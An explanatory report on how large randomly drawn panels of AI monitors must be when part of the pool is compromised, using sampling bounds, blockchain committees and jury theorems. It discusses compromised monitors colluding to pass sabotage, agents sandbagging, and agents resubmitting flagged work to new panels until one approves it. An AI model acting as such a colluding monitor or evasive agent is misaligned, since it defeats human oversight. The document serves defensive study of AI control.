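# Random panels of AI monitors drawn from a partly compromised pool: how large they must be

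## The problem: judging many tasks with monitors that cannot all be trusted

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads the work of another AI system and flags whatever looks harmful, dishonest or plainly wrong. It usually reads a transcript of everything an agent did on a task. An agent is a model that runs commands and edits files by itself. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the policy institute GovAI, describes the usual arrangement inside AI companies, in which the monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted, and human reviewers look at the ones it flags and decide what to do.

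Companies use AI monitors because there is too much output for people to read. OpenAI ran one such system on its internal coding agents for five months and covered tens of millions of transcripts, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate-severity alert, and many of those came from OpenAI's own staff testing the system. OpenAI has since added more layers to the check. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on the model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Third-party organisations and governments also use AI monitors, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026).

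The monitors are themselves AI models. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe that developers often build them from their own internal models, and that they are now the main oversight of agents working inside the companies. If a model has picked up aims its developer did not intend, a monitor built from it may have them too, and may let misbehavior by another such model through. monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to test six claims about monitoring, one of which is that the monitors are trusted.

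An operator who cannot determine whether that claim is true of each monitor can still ask several of them and count votes. The question here is how many it should ask for the result to stay reliable over thousands or millions of tasks.

### Why a panel, and why by lot

Panels of models were first used to reduce bias and cost, not to guard against compromised models. At the time, researchers usually had one large model, GPT-4, grade the answers of large language models (LLMs). *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) instead used a "panel of LLM evaluators", made up of three smaller models from three developers, each scoring the answer separately. The panel took the verdict with the most votes on right-or-wrong questions and averaged the scores on five-point scales.

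The panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did on all three question sets where Verga and colleagues measured agreement. On one set, the panel's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627. The panel also cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4. On another set, though, one of the panel's three models scored 0.873 alone, slightly above the panel's 0.867. The same three models judged every question, and the researchers had no reason to suspect any of them of voting wrongly on purpose.

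In this report, a *monitor* is any model or human rater that inspects a piece of work and votes to pass or flag it. The *pool* is the set of all N monitors an operator can call on. K of them, a share f = K/N, are *compromised*, meaning they deliberately vote for the wrong outcome when it matters, alone or with others. The rest are *sound*, meaning they try to vote correctly but can be mistaken. A *panel* is the group of n pool members that judges one task.

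The *decision rule* turns the panel's votes into a verdict. It may require a majority or a higher threshold, or let any single flag stop the work. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, proposed another arrangement, in which cases go to a human whenever the judges disagree too much. The paper tested four small models as judges of legal compliance and found that none was best on every criterion. Under any rule, a panel is *captured* when compromised members hold enough seats to decide the outcome.

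To pick the panel by hand, the operator would need to know which monitors to trust, and a compromised model that behaves well in tests will look trustworthy. Choosing by a fair lottery, or *sortition*, avoids that judgement and prevents anyone from stacking the panel. The idea is as old as the Athenian juries, and Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, argues that its main historical use was to stop factions from capturing public bodies. He takes his reasoning from the political theorist Peter Stone: any procedure that lets good reasons influence a choice also lets in bad ones, and only a random procedure excludes both.

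Bagg finds two further advantages in sortition that carry over less well to AI monitors. Ordinary citizens have no political career to protect, and they do not share the blind spots of a political class. Both advantages depend on who the citizens are, and drawing lots among twenty language models does not make any of them an outsider. A lottery also ignores whatever the operator knows about which monitors are good, so appointing the panel is better where that knowledge is solid.

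### A pool of twenty

Suppose a pool has 20 monitors, 4 of them compromised, and a lottery draws panels of 3 that decide by majority. The lottery could produce 1,140 different panels. A panel is captured if it has two or three compromised members. There are 6 × 16 = 96 panels with two compromised members and one sound one, and 4 panels with three compromised members, so 100 of the 1,140 panels are captured, or about 8.8%.

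| Compromised members on the panel | Possible panels | Share of draws | Expected number in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560 | 49.1% | 4,912 |
| 1 | 480 | 42.1% | 4,211 |
| 2 (captured) | 96 | 8.4% | 842 |
| 3 (captured) | 4 | 0.4% | 35 |

These figures depend heavily on the decision rule. If any single flag stops the work, compromised members can get bad work passed only by filling all three seats, which happens in 4 draws out of 1,140. But one compromised member is then enough to block good work, and 51% of panels have at least one. Honest errors also block good work under this rule. Three sound monitors that each wrongly flag 5% of good work, independently of one another, would together stop about 14% of it. The rest of this section covers only majority voting and the danger that bad work passes.

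### One fixed panel or a fresh draw each time

Suppose the operator has 10,000 tasks to judge. It can draw one panel at the start and keep it, or draw a new panel for every task.

A fixed panel has an 8.8% chance of being captured for all 10,000 tasks and a 91.2% chance of being captured for none. If the operator draws a new panel for each task, the number of captured tasks would fall between roughly 820 and 935 in 95% of deployments. The expected number is 877 either way, so redrawing makes the monitoring no safer on average.

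A captured task does harm only if it contains sabotage, so the number of attacks matters too. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 tasks contain sabotage and the saboteur cannot see which panel it will face.

- Under the fixed panel, there is a 91.2% chance that none of the ten meets a captured panel and an 8.8% chance that all ten do.
- Under fresh draws, the chance that none does falls to about 40%, while the chance that all ten do is negligible.

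With a single attack the two schemes are exactly equal, at 8.8%.

The better choice depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If the first failure does nearly all the damage, as when an agent copies its own weights out of the company, the fixed panel is better because it is much more likely to get through the whole deployment without being captured. Fresh draws are better where the operator can absorb or repair scattered failures but could not survive failure on every task. This is probably true of routine code review, where nine bad verdicts in a hundred would make the software worse, but a hundred in a hundred would give the compromised monitors control of the codebase. If harm adds up task by task, an operator that cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either.

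Drawing a new panel for each task can help identify compromised monitors. Each monitor serves with many different colleagues, so over thousands of tasks the voting record can show which ones repeatedly approve work that is later found to be bad. On a fixed panel of three with two compromised members, the honest member looks like the outlier. But new draws also give an agent more chances to get bad work approved. If it may resubmit flagged work to a new panel each time, eight tries give it a better than even chance of drawing a panel controlled by compromised monitors. Sending resubmitted work back to the panel that flagged it prevents this.

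Some operators will not accept a steady rate of failure. They can set a *failure allowance*, δ, which is the highest chance they will accept of even one panel being captured over the *deployment length*, the number of tasks T. With fresh draws and a chance p of capture per draw, the chance of at least one captured panel is 1 − (1 − p)^T. For an allowance of 1% over 10,000 tasks, p can be at most about one in a million. The panel of three, at 8.8%, is about 87,000 times too high. The fixed version also exceeds the allowance, but by far less. The obvious way to close the gap is to draw larger panels from the same pool.

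### Outvoted, or mistaken together

A panel can return the wrong verdict without being captured, because sound members also make mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the evaluator METR investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to hand much of the reading to AI analysts at a cost of roughly $400,000. METR's report warned that the investigation was "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive". Deceptive analysts would be compromised members of a panel. The report also warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models doing the reading, would often uncritically adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. An analyst that is too easily persuaded is a sound member making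 a mistake, and every copy of it is liable to make the same one.

Honest mistakes matter more than the 8.8% suggests, even when they are independent. The *detection chance*, d, is the chance that a sound monitor flags work that should be flagged. When Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on labelled transcripts, the strongest caught around 80% of sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do) at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts. Suppose d is 80% in the pool of twenty and sound members err independently. A panel with no compromised member then passes 10.4% of bad work. A panel with one compromised member passes 36%, because both sound members must catch the problem, and a captured panel passes whatever its compromised members want passed.

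Averaged over all draws, about 29% of bad work gets through. Capture accounts for just under 9 points of that. The largest part, about 15 points, comes from panels with one compromised member, where a mistake by one honest member is enough to create a majority for approving bad work. A single monitor that the operator knew to be sound would miss only 20%, but one drawn at random from the pool would miss 36%, more than the panel does.

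All of this assumes independent errors, which is optimistic because monitors tend to fail on the same tasks. What a monitor misses depends on the kind of attack. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. If the other sound monitors in the pool are weak against the same kind of attack, the task becomes a *common miss*, meaning that all or nearly all sound monitors get it wrong. The chance that any one task is a common miss is q.

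Capture happens in 100 of the 1,140 possible draws, so a redraw will probably give a clean panel. In a common miss, where every sound member of the pool misses the same problem, all 1,140 panels give the wrong verdict and redrawing does not help. More seats and a fair lottery guard against capture, while a common miss calls for a monitor that can detect what the others miss. The operator may not know which remedy it needs, because a unanimous vote to pass bad work looks the same in the log in either case.

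The value of d will not stay the same either. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and concluded that today's monitoring depends on properties of current models, such as reasoning in readable text, that are likely to erode.

### Four views of the panel

The right panel size depends on which of these failures an operator fears most, and there are four main positions. The optimistic one is that random panels of moderate size suffice, because the chance of capture falls so fast with added seats that even millions of tasks do not require a very large panel. A second is that added seats soon stop helping, because sound monitors fail on the same tasks and each new opinion mostly repeats earlier ones. A third is that operators should keep the panel small and focus on who sits on it and how to count their votes. The bleakest is that capable AI monitors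 would act together whichever panel was drawn, so K would in effect be the whole pool.

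## The view that random panels of moderate size suffice

The panel of three missed the 1% failure allowance over 10,000 tasks by a factor of about 87,000. Supporters of moderate panels think a modest number of extra seats can close that gap. Their argument comes from sampling theory, and designers of distributed computer networks already rely on it. In these networks, an attacker controls some of a large pool of machines, and there isn't time to consult every machine about every decision. The network therefore picks a committee at random, large enough that the attacker almost never gets control of it.

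### How fast the chance of capture falls

In *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) propose that randomly drawn human jurors settle disputes about whether online content is true, and they calculate how often colluding jurors would hold a majority. If 20% of the pool colludes, the chance is 1.2% for a jury of 11, about 0.1% for a jury of 21, 8 in a million for a jury of 41, and 7 in a billion for a jury of 71.

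A short derivation shows why the chance falls so quickly. Suppose each of the n seats has a chance f of going to a compromised member, and let X be the number of compromised members on the panel. For any number s greater than 1, let the score of a panel be s^X, so that each compromised member multiplies the score by s.

1. A panel captured under majority voting has at least n/2 compromised members, so its score is at least s^(n/2).
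2. A sound member multiplies the score by 1 and a compromised member multiplies it by s. The average score over all draws is therefore (1 − f + fs)^n.
3. Scores are never negative, so the share of panels scoring s^(n/2) or more cannot exceed the average score divided by s^(n/2). (If more than a tenth of panels scored 100, the average would have to be above 10.)
4. The chance of capture is therefore at most ((1 − f + fs)/√s)^n. This is smallest when s = (1 − f)/f, which gives **(4f(1 − f))^(n/2)**.

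At f = 0.2 the bound is 0.8^n, so each extra seat cuts it by 20%. At f = 0.4 each extra seat cuts it by only 2%. At f = 0.5 the bound equals 1 for every n, and no panel is large enough.

Step 2 treats the seats as independent, as if each monitor went back into the pool before the next draw. A real panel doesn't seat the same monitor twice, which helps the operator because each compromised member seated leaves fewer in the pool for the remaining seats. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the bound still holds when monitors are drawn without replacement, and Greene and Wellner (2017) explain that his theorem covers every bound derived in this way. The theorem shows that the average of any convex function of X (one whose graph curves upwards) is no larger without replacement than with it. The score s^X is convex, so the average in step 2 is no larger for a real panel.

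### From one task to a million

For a whole deployment, the operator can use the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Over T tasks, the chance of even one captured panel is at most T × (4f(1 − f))^(n/2). Setting this equal to the failure allowance δ and solving for n gives

**n ≥ ln(T/δ) / (−½ ln(4f(1 − f))).**

The union bound requires only that each draw is fair, so the draws need not be independent of one another. The table applies the formula with an allowance of 1%. Each figure is the smallest odd number of seats that meets this allowance, since an odd panel can't tie.

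| Compromised share f | 10,000 tasks | 1 million tasks | 1 billion tasks | 1 million tasks, exact tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 37 | 51 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 63 | 83 | 115 | 71 |
| 0.3 | 159 | 213 | 291 | 181 |
| 0.4 | 677 | 903 | 1,241 | about 770 |

The optimists base their case on how little the figures change across a row. Panel size grows with the logarithm of T, so at f = 0.2, ten times as many tasks require only about 10 more seats. Increasing the number of tasks from ten thousand to a billion less than doubles the panel. For ten million tasks, roughly the scale of OpenAI's monitoring system, the formula gives 93 seats.

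The last column uses the exact binomial probability instead of the bound, which is valid when the pool is much larger than the panel. The bound overstates the required panel size by about a sixth, a small error for such a simple formula. Other common bounds are looser. Barbosa and colleagues use one of Hoeffding's, exp(−2n(½ − f)²), which gives 103 seats at f = 0.2 for a million tasks.

*HoldOut SGD* (Azulay, Globerson and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound for repeated draws directly. It concerns federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model and some may be malicious. In every round, a new random committee votes on which proposed updates to accept. If the committee has at least 2(1 + 2f)/(1 − 2f)² × ln(T/δ) members, the chance that malicious devices have a majority in at least one of T rounds is below δ. For f = 0.2 and a million rounds, this comes to about 144 members,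 twice the exact figure. The four methods give different panel sizes for the same problem, but in all of them the size grows with the logarithm of T.

However, a rule of thumb that ignores the number of tasks, T, can be badly wrong. Barbosa and colleagues advise that beyond 41 jurors, extra seats add negligible security at typical levels of corruption. That is reasonable for a single dispute. But if 20% of the pool is compromised, a panel of 41 would be captured about 8 times in a million tasks, while a panel of 71 would reduce the expected number of captures to 0.007.

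The results down each column are less encouraging. Doubling f from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the required panel size by almost eleven, so underestimating f is a much more serious error than underestimating T. By Barbosa and colleagues' exact figures, a panel of 81 is captured less than once in a billion draws when 20% of the pool is compromised, but 76 times in a million when 30% is, which is over 100,000 times as often. The optimistic view therefore depends on a trustworthy upper limit on f, which can't be derived from sampling theory.

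### Small pools

Few operators have hundreds of different monitors to draw from. For 10,000 tasks, the formula gives a panel of 63 seats, more than three times the size of the pool of twenty. Counting panels exactly is better for small pools, and it gives a more favourable result than the formula does.

| Seats | Captured, 4 of 20 compromised | Captured, 5 of 20 compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 14.0% |
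| 5 | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| 7 | 0.72% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 0 | 0.81% |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

If the pool has four compromised monitors, they cannot capture a panel of nine, because a majority requires five votes. In general, K compromised monitors cannot capture a panel of n members if n ≥ 2K + 1. This holds for any number of tasks, even if an attacker picks the panel. A panel of nine is therefore large enough for 10,000 tasks, while a panel of three is not.

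The guarantee fails if K is too low, even by one. If five members are compromised instead of four, they capture the nine-seat panel in 0.81% of draws. An operator that seats 2K + 1 monitors should therefore set K to the largest number of compromised members it could plausibly face, not to its best guess.

The limit of this approach is to seat the whole pool. Gaži, Kiayias and Russell point out in *Fait Accompli Committee Selection* that a committee that includes every party has exactly the population's share of corrupt members, so an unlucky draw cannot happen. A pool of twenty with up to nine compromised members always has a sound majority if all twenty vote, so the only reason to seat fewer is cost.

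Medium-sized pools get part of the same benefit. Serfling (1974) derived bounds that tighten as the panel takes up more of the pool. For a panel of n monitors drawn from a pool of N, the bounds include a factor of 1 − (n − 1)/N, which *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) describes as a dramatic improvement when n is large. For a pool of 200 with 40 compromised monitors and a million tasks to judge, Hoeffding's bound gives 103 seats, and Serfling's factor reduces that to 69. An exact count gives 49, compared with 71 for a very large pool. Capture becomes impossible at 81 seats, fewer than the 83 from the general formula.

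Gaži and colleagues also reduce the role of chance in the draw without seating everyone. They work on blockchains, shared ledgers kept by many computers, where a party's chance of a seat depends on how much money it has staked. In their example, one party holds a third of the stake, many tiny parties hold the rest, and an attacker can corrupt a third of the total. If all 30 seats are drawn at random, the attacker gets at least half of them about 4% of the time. If the large party instead gets a fixed 10 seats and only the other 20 are drawn at random, this happens about 2% of the time. Fixing the seats helps because the large party can't get more than its share by chance. Panel designers could likewise give a fixed third of the seats to a model that makes up a third of the monitor pool.

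### Sizes in working networks

In practice, blockchain designers often choose committees with many more than 71 or 83 members. Most of the difference comes from how many seats an attacker needs.

In *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding*, Dang, Dinh and colleagues (2018) split a network into committees that each keep part of the ledger. They assume that an attacker controls 25% of the machines, and they want each committee's chance of failure to be at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Under the standard voting protocol, an attacker with a third of the seats can break a committee, so each committee needs more than 600 members. They also use trusted hardware to stop a machine from sending conflicting messages to other members. The attacker then needs half the seats, and 80 members are enough.

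The gap between the compromised share of the pool, 25%, and the share of the panel an attacker needs is three times as wide when the attacker needs half as when it needs a third. Panel size varies roughly with the inverse square of that gap, so the panel in the one-half case should be about a ninth the size. It is actually a seventh or an eighth. Monitors that report to a single operator are in this easier case. The operator sees every vote, so no monitor can tell two colleagues different things, and a simple majority works.

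Dang and colleagues also add up failure chances over repeated draws, as the union bound does. Their network reshuffles its committees a few machines at a time, so each committee passes through a series of intermediate memberships. With ten committees of 80 and six machines moving at a time, there are about 12 of these, and the combined chance of failure is about 1 in 100,000, which is low enough for occasional reshuffles. An operator drawing a new panel for each of a million tasks would expect about one capture at 2⁻²⁰ per draw, so 80 seats would be too few. At f = 0.25 the formula gives 129 seats.

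The cryptocurrency Algorand uses bigger committees still. Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, in *Algorand*, assume that honest users hold 80% of the money, and they draw committees with an expected 2,000 seats by a lottery weighted by money. A decision needs more than 68.5% of the expected seats, or 1,370 votes. The committee has to meet two conditions:

- The honest members must be able to reach 1,370 votes by themselves, or the network could stall. On average there are 1,600 of them.
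- Half of the honest members plus all the malicious ones must not exceed 1,370, or users could end up accepting different blocks. On average this group has 1,200.

Both conditions leave fairly little room for chance, and the number of seats filled varies from draw to draw. Gilad and colleagues calculate that 2,000 expected seats keep the chance of breaking either condition to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per draw. By the union bound, the chance of a break anywhere in two million draws is then at most 1%. They use 10,000 seats and a threshold of 74% for the step that makes a block final, which must be safe even if an attacker temporarily controls the network.

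Algorand's 2,000 seats and the table's 71 are both meant for a similar number of draws from a pool with the same share compromised. Algorand needs the extra seats to meet a stricter guarantee, which is unnecessary for an operator who counts all the votes in one place.

Azulay and colleagues tested committees far smaller than their own theorem requires. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier for 1,000 rounds, drawing 12 voters per round from a pool of 100, about a third of it malicious. For a 1% allowance, the theorem would require about 330 seats, more than the pool contains. By an exact count, malicious voters would have had an outright majority in about 5% of the rounds. The classifier still lost only about 15% of its accuracy, compared with 50% and more than 65% under two other defences. Later rounds of training can repair the damage done by a bad one. The sizes in the table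 are meant for deployments where a single captured panel is unacceptable, and they are larger than necessary for an operator whose failures can be repaired in the same way.

### Safe panels need not be representative

People who organise citizens' assemblies also ask how large a random panel must be, but they get different answers because they want the panel to resemble the population. In *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) call a panel representative if the distribution of some characteristic among its members is within a distance ε of the distribution in the whole population. For ℓ characteristics at once, with a chance of failure δ, they prove that a panel of order (1/ε²) × (log ℓ + log(1/δ)) is enough. As with capture, this size does not depend on the size of the population, and it grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. It grows much faster as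 ε shrinks, and halving the permitted error takes four times as many members.

A panel of monitors only has to keep its compromised members below half, even if their share differs from the pool's. With 83 seats and 20% of the pool compromised, the compromised share of the panel would range from about 11% to 29% in 95% of draws. That range gives a poor estimate of the pool, but it is well below 50%. Getting within one percentage point of the true share in 95% of draws would take about 6,100 seats.

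The two problems become the same as f approaches one half. Hoeffding's bound can be written as n ≥ ln(T/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the gap between f and one half. At f = 0.2 the gap is 0.3, so the panel only has to reflect the pool roughly. At f = 0.4 the gap is 0.1, and the panel has to reflect the pool quite accurately to be safe, which is why it needs the 900 seats. Brustle and colleagues also show that a panel choosing a location for a facility needs only on the order of log(1/δ) members to make a very bad choice unlikely.

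### Letting a single flag stop the work

Under the any-flag rule, the chance that compromised members fill every seat and get bad work through is f^n in a large pool. At f = 0.2, a million tasks with a 1% allowance need 12 seats instead of 83, and at f = 0.4 they need 21.

Good work again suffers, because with 12 seats and f = 0.2, 93% of panels contain at least one compromised member able to block it. The compromised members could halt the whole operation, and an operator under pressure to ship would probably start overriding flags, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

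The rule works much better when a third party can check the flag. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a network in which strangers' computers run a language model for paying users, and randomly chosen verifiers check that the computers ran it properly. An attacker who wants to hide cheating "must corrupt or block all verifiers selected for a given task". A single honest verifier can submit a short cryptographic proof that the output does not follow from the model's computation, and a program on the blockchain checks the proof. A false accusation would fail that check, so a malicious verifier can't use one to block honest work.

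Monitors of AI agents can sometimes meet this standard. A monitor might point to the command that deleted a log file, or supply an input that makes the agent's code leak a password. For such flags, a small panel with an any-flag rule seems to give good protection for its size. But many flags are judgement calls, such as that an agent seems to be holding back effort, and come with no proof to check. The operator then has to send the case to people or go back to counting votes.

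### When sound monitors miss things

The sizes so far assume that sound monitors always vote correctly. Under majority voting, dropping that assumption weakens the view that moderate panels suffice more than adding tasks does. If a sound monitor notices a problem with probability d, a randomly drawn panel member votes correctly on work that should be flagged with probability (1 − f)d, because it must be sound and also notice the problem. The formula still applies, with 1 − (1 − f)d in place of f. The table gives the results at f = 0.2 for a million tasks that all contain something to flag, assuming sound monitors make mistakes independently.

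| Detection chance d | Correct votes per seat | Seats under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% | 83 |
| 0.9 | 72% | 173 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 453 |
| 0.7 | 56% | about 2,540 |
| 0.6 | 48% | no size works |

If sound monitors catch 80% of bad work, as Hall and Thompson's strongest auditors did on sandbagging, the panel needs about 450 seats. At 70% it needs about 2,540, which is not a moderate size. Below 62.5%, the average seat is more likely to vote wrongly than correctly on bad work, so adding seats makes the panel worse. When 30% of the pool is compromised, sound monitors have to catch more than 71% of bad work for a majority panel to work at all.

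Bad work is usually rare, which reduces the required panel size a little. A miss can do harm only on a task that contains bad work. If only 1,000 of the million tasks do, the panel needed at d = 0.7 falls from about 2,540 seats to about 1,590. The reduction is small because panel size grows with the logarithm of the number of such tasks, so adding or removing many of them changes it little.

Changing the decision rule reduces the number of seats needed much more. With d = 0.7, an any-flag panel needs 23 seats, but it would be close to useless in practice, because honest mistakes alone would stop about 61% of good work if each sound monitor wrongly flags 5% of it. A threshold between one flag and a majority does better. At f = 0.2 and d = 0.7, bad work draws flags from 56% of seats on average if compromised members never flag it. Good work draws flags from at most 24% on average, even if every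 compromised member flags it out of malice. A majority rule sets the threshold at 50%, very close to the 56% average for bad work. If the operator instead blocks work when 40% of the panel flags it, about 360 seats are enough to keep both kinds of error below one in a hundred million per task.

This is probably the best version of the optimistic view. A panel of a few hundred monitors can still work when one-fifth of the pool is compromised and the sound monitors miss 30% of what they should catch. But the monitors' mistakes have to be independent, and the operator has to know roughly how often its monitors flag good and bad work so that it can set the threshold between the two rates.

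A panel of 83 would still cost about $33 million if every seat cost as much as METR's $400,000 review. Most transcripts are shorter than the ones METR had to read, though, and cheap models could fill many of the seats. The operator can also avoid paying for every seat by running checkers one after another and stopping when the remaining votes can't change the result, as Watts and Sokol suggest in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. On an 83-seat majority panel with a fifth of its members voting wrongly, the result would be settled after about 52 votes on average.

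Watts and Sokol also tested a panel of AI checkers in practice. In their system, one model writes an answer and n copies of a checker vote on it. If fewer than k approve, the model writes a new answer and the checkers vote again. None of the checkers is malicious, so the tests cover only honest mistakes. In one task, GPT-4o-mini answered a maths problem, a user then insisted on a wrong answer, and the model ended up wrong 62% of the time. In the other, a customer service bot built on GPT-3.5 gave away a password in 22% of its replies to a trick prompt. With six checkers and four approvals required, the failure rates fell to 15.6% and 3.2%.

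Watts and Sokol then estimated that larger panels could bring the failure rate on the maths task down to one in a trillion at 50 times the cost of using no checkers. This estimate assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of approval, and it extrapolates over many orders of magnitude, since the tests confirmed only the rates for six checkers. When they instead gave each sampled answer its own measured approval rate, the cost of reaching that failure rate rose from 50 to 109 times for the maths task, and from 41 to 160 times for the password task. Some bad answers are approved by far more of the checkers than others are, and those are the ones that get past a large panel.

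## The view that added seats soon stop helping

Some bad work fools most monitors at once. On the second view, these shared mistakes limit a panel long before unlucky draws do. At f = 0.2, compromised members capture a panel of 83 less than once in a hundred million draws, but that low rate doesn't help if the sound members all misread a transcript in the same way.

### Condorcet's theorem and correlated juries

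In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the result behind most arguments for larger panels. Suppose an odd number of jurors vote independently between two answers, and each is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, divides the theorem into two parts: the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. At p = 0.7, a jury of 3 is right 78% of the time, a jury of 9 about 90%, and a jury of 21 about 97%.

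The proof compares a jury with one that has two more members. The newcomers can change the verdict only if the others are split by a single vote. If the wrong side leads by one, two correct newcomers rescue the verdict, and if the right side leads by one, two mistaken newcomers spoil it. For a jury that grows from 2m − 1 members to 2m + 1, the net gain in accuracy is

**C(2m − 1, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^m × (2p − 1),**

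where C(2m − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m jurors from 2m − 1. This is positive whenever p is above one half. The whole gain comes from close votes, though. If jurors tend to be right together and wrong together, close votes are rarer, and the newcomers usually can't affect the result.

Boland, Proschan and Tong modelled this in 1989 with a jury in which each of the other jurors copies an opinion leader's vote with some probability. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, review this literature and note that one influential source can cap a group's accuracy however large the group becomes. The cap can appear suddenly as copying increases. Suppose the leader and the jurors are each right 80% of the time when judging independently. When the leader is wrong, a juror who copies with probability c votes correctly with probability 0.8(1 − c). If c is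 below 37.5%, a large enough jury overrules the leader. If c is above 37.5%, a large jury is wrong whenever the leader is, which is 20% of the time. A shared base model or shared training data could have the same effect on a panel of monitors, even though the panel has no leader.

Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that both parts of Condorcet's theorem can still hold when votes are somewhat correlated. According to Kaniovski's summary, the average correlation must stay below a limit that gets stricter as the jury grows. Braha and de Aguiar describe a similar condition in Pivato's 2017 theorem for large populations, which requires the average covariance between voters to become small as their number rises. A large electorate could meet that condition if people mostly influence their neighbours, since a new voter would then have little connection to most of the others. A pool of language models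 does not meet it if each new model shares as many errors with the existing ones as they share with each other.

Monitors also read the same transcript, which would matter even if they had nothing else in common. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the hair, and adding jurors adds no evidence. Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority converges to the chance that an ideal observer would draw the right conclusion from the shared evidence. A transcript that leaves out the command that did the damage would mislead even an ideal observer, so ten thousand careful monitors would still pass it.

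Dietrich and Spiekermann later proved a version that covers misleading circumstances of any kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that larger groups still do better under their assumptions, but accuracy converges to a limit below 1 unless the voters are always more likely to be right than wrong. This second view can therefore be correct even if extra seats do no harm, as long as they soon stop helping.

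### How many votes a panel is worth

How soon added seats stop helping depends on the correlation between monitors' errors. Each vote scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose every monitor has the same error rate, so that every score has the same variance σ². Let φ be the correlation between any two monitors' scores, so that φ is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together.

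1. The variance of the sum of n scores has n terms equal to σ² and n(n − 1) terms equal to φσ².
2. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's share of wrong votes, which is σ²(1 + (n − 1)φ)/n.
3. A panel of m independent monitors would have a variance of σ²/m.
4. The two variances are equal when **m = n/(1 + (n − 1)φ)**.

This m is the panel's number of *effective votes*, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel's votes do. If φ is above zero, m approaches 1/φ as the panel grows and never exceeds it. Survey statisticians use the same formula and usually cite Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook for it.

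Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the ceiling by splitting each judge's error into a part shared by all judges and a part specific to that judge. Averaging over n judges divides the variance of the judge-specific part by n but does not reduce the shared part.

| Error correlation φ | Votes from 9 seats | Votes from 83 seats | Ceiling | Seats for 90% of the ceiling |
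|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 16.3 | 20 | 171 |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 10 | 81 |
| 0.20 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 | 36 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | about 14 |
| 0.49 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | about 9 |

If the correlation between monitors were 0.05, large panels would still be much better than small ones. At 0.39, going from 9 seats to 83 adds the equivalent of about a third of an independent vote.

### Kohli's nine judges

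Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The items came from ChaosNLI, where each has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

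Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets, taking equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement among the human labellers. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, use the task just described. In the third, AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations.

On MNLI, the nine judges were each wrong on 28% to 36% of items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%.

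Kohli estimated what independent judges would have achieved by simulating panels in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors at each of three levels of difficulty but voted independently of the others. These panels were right about 94% of the time, 22 points above the real panels. Only 7% of that gap was explained by some items being hard for everyone, with difficulty measured by human disagreement. The figure rose to 13.5% when Kohli used ten levels of difficulty instead of three.

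| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

RewardBench, which Kohli added as a check, asks judges to pick the better of two answers.

The judges tended to make errors on the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

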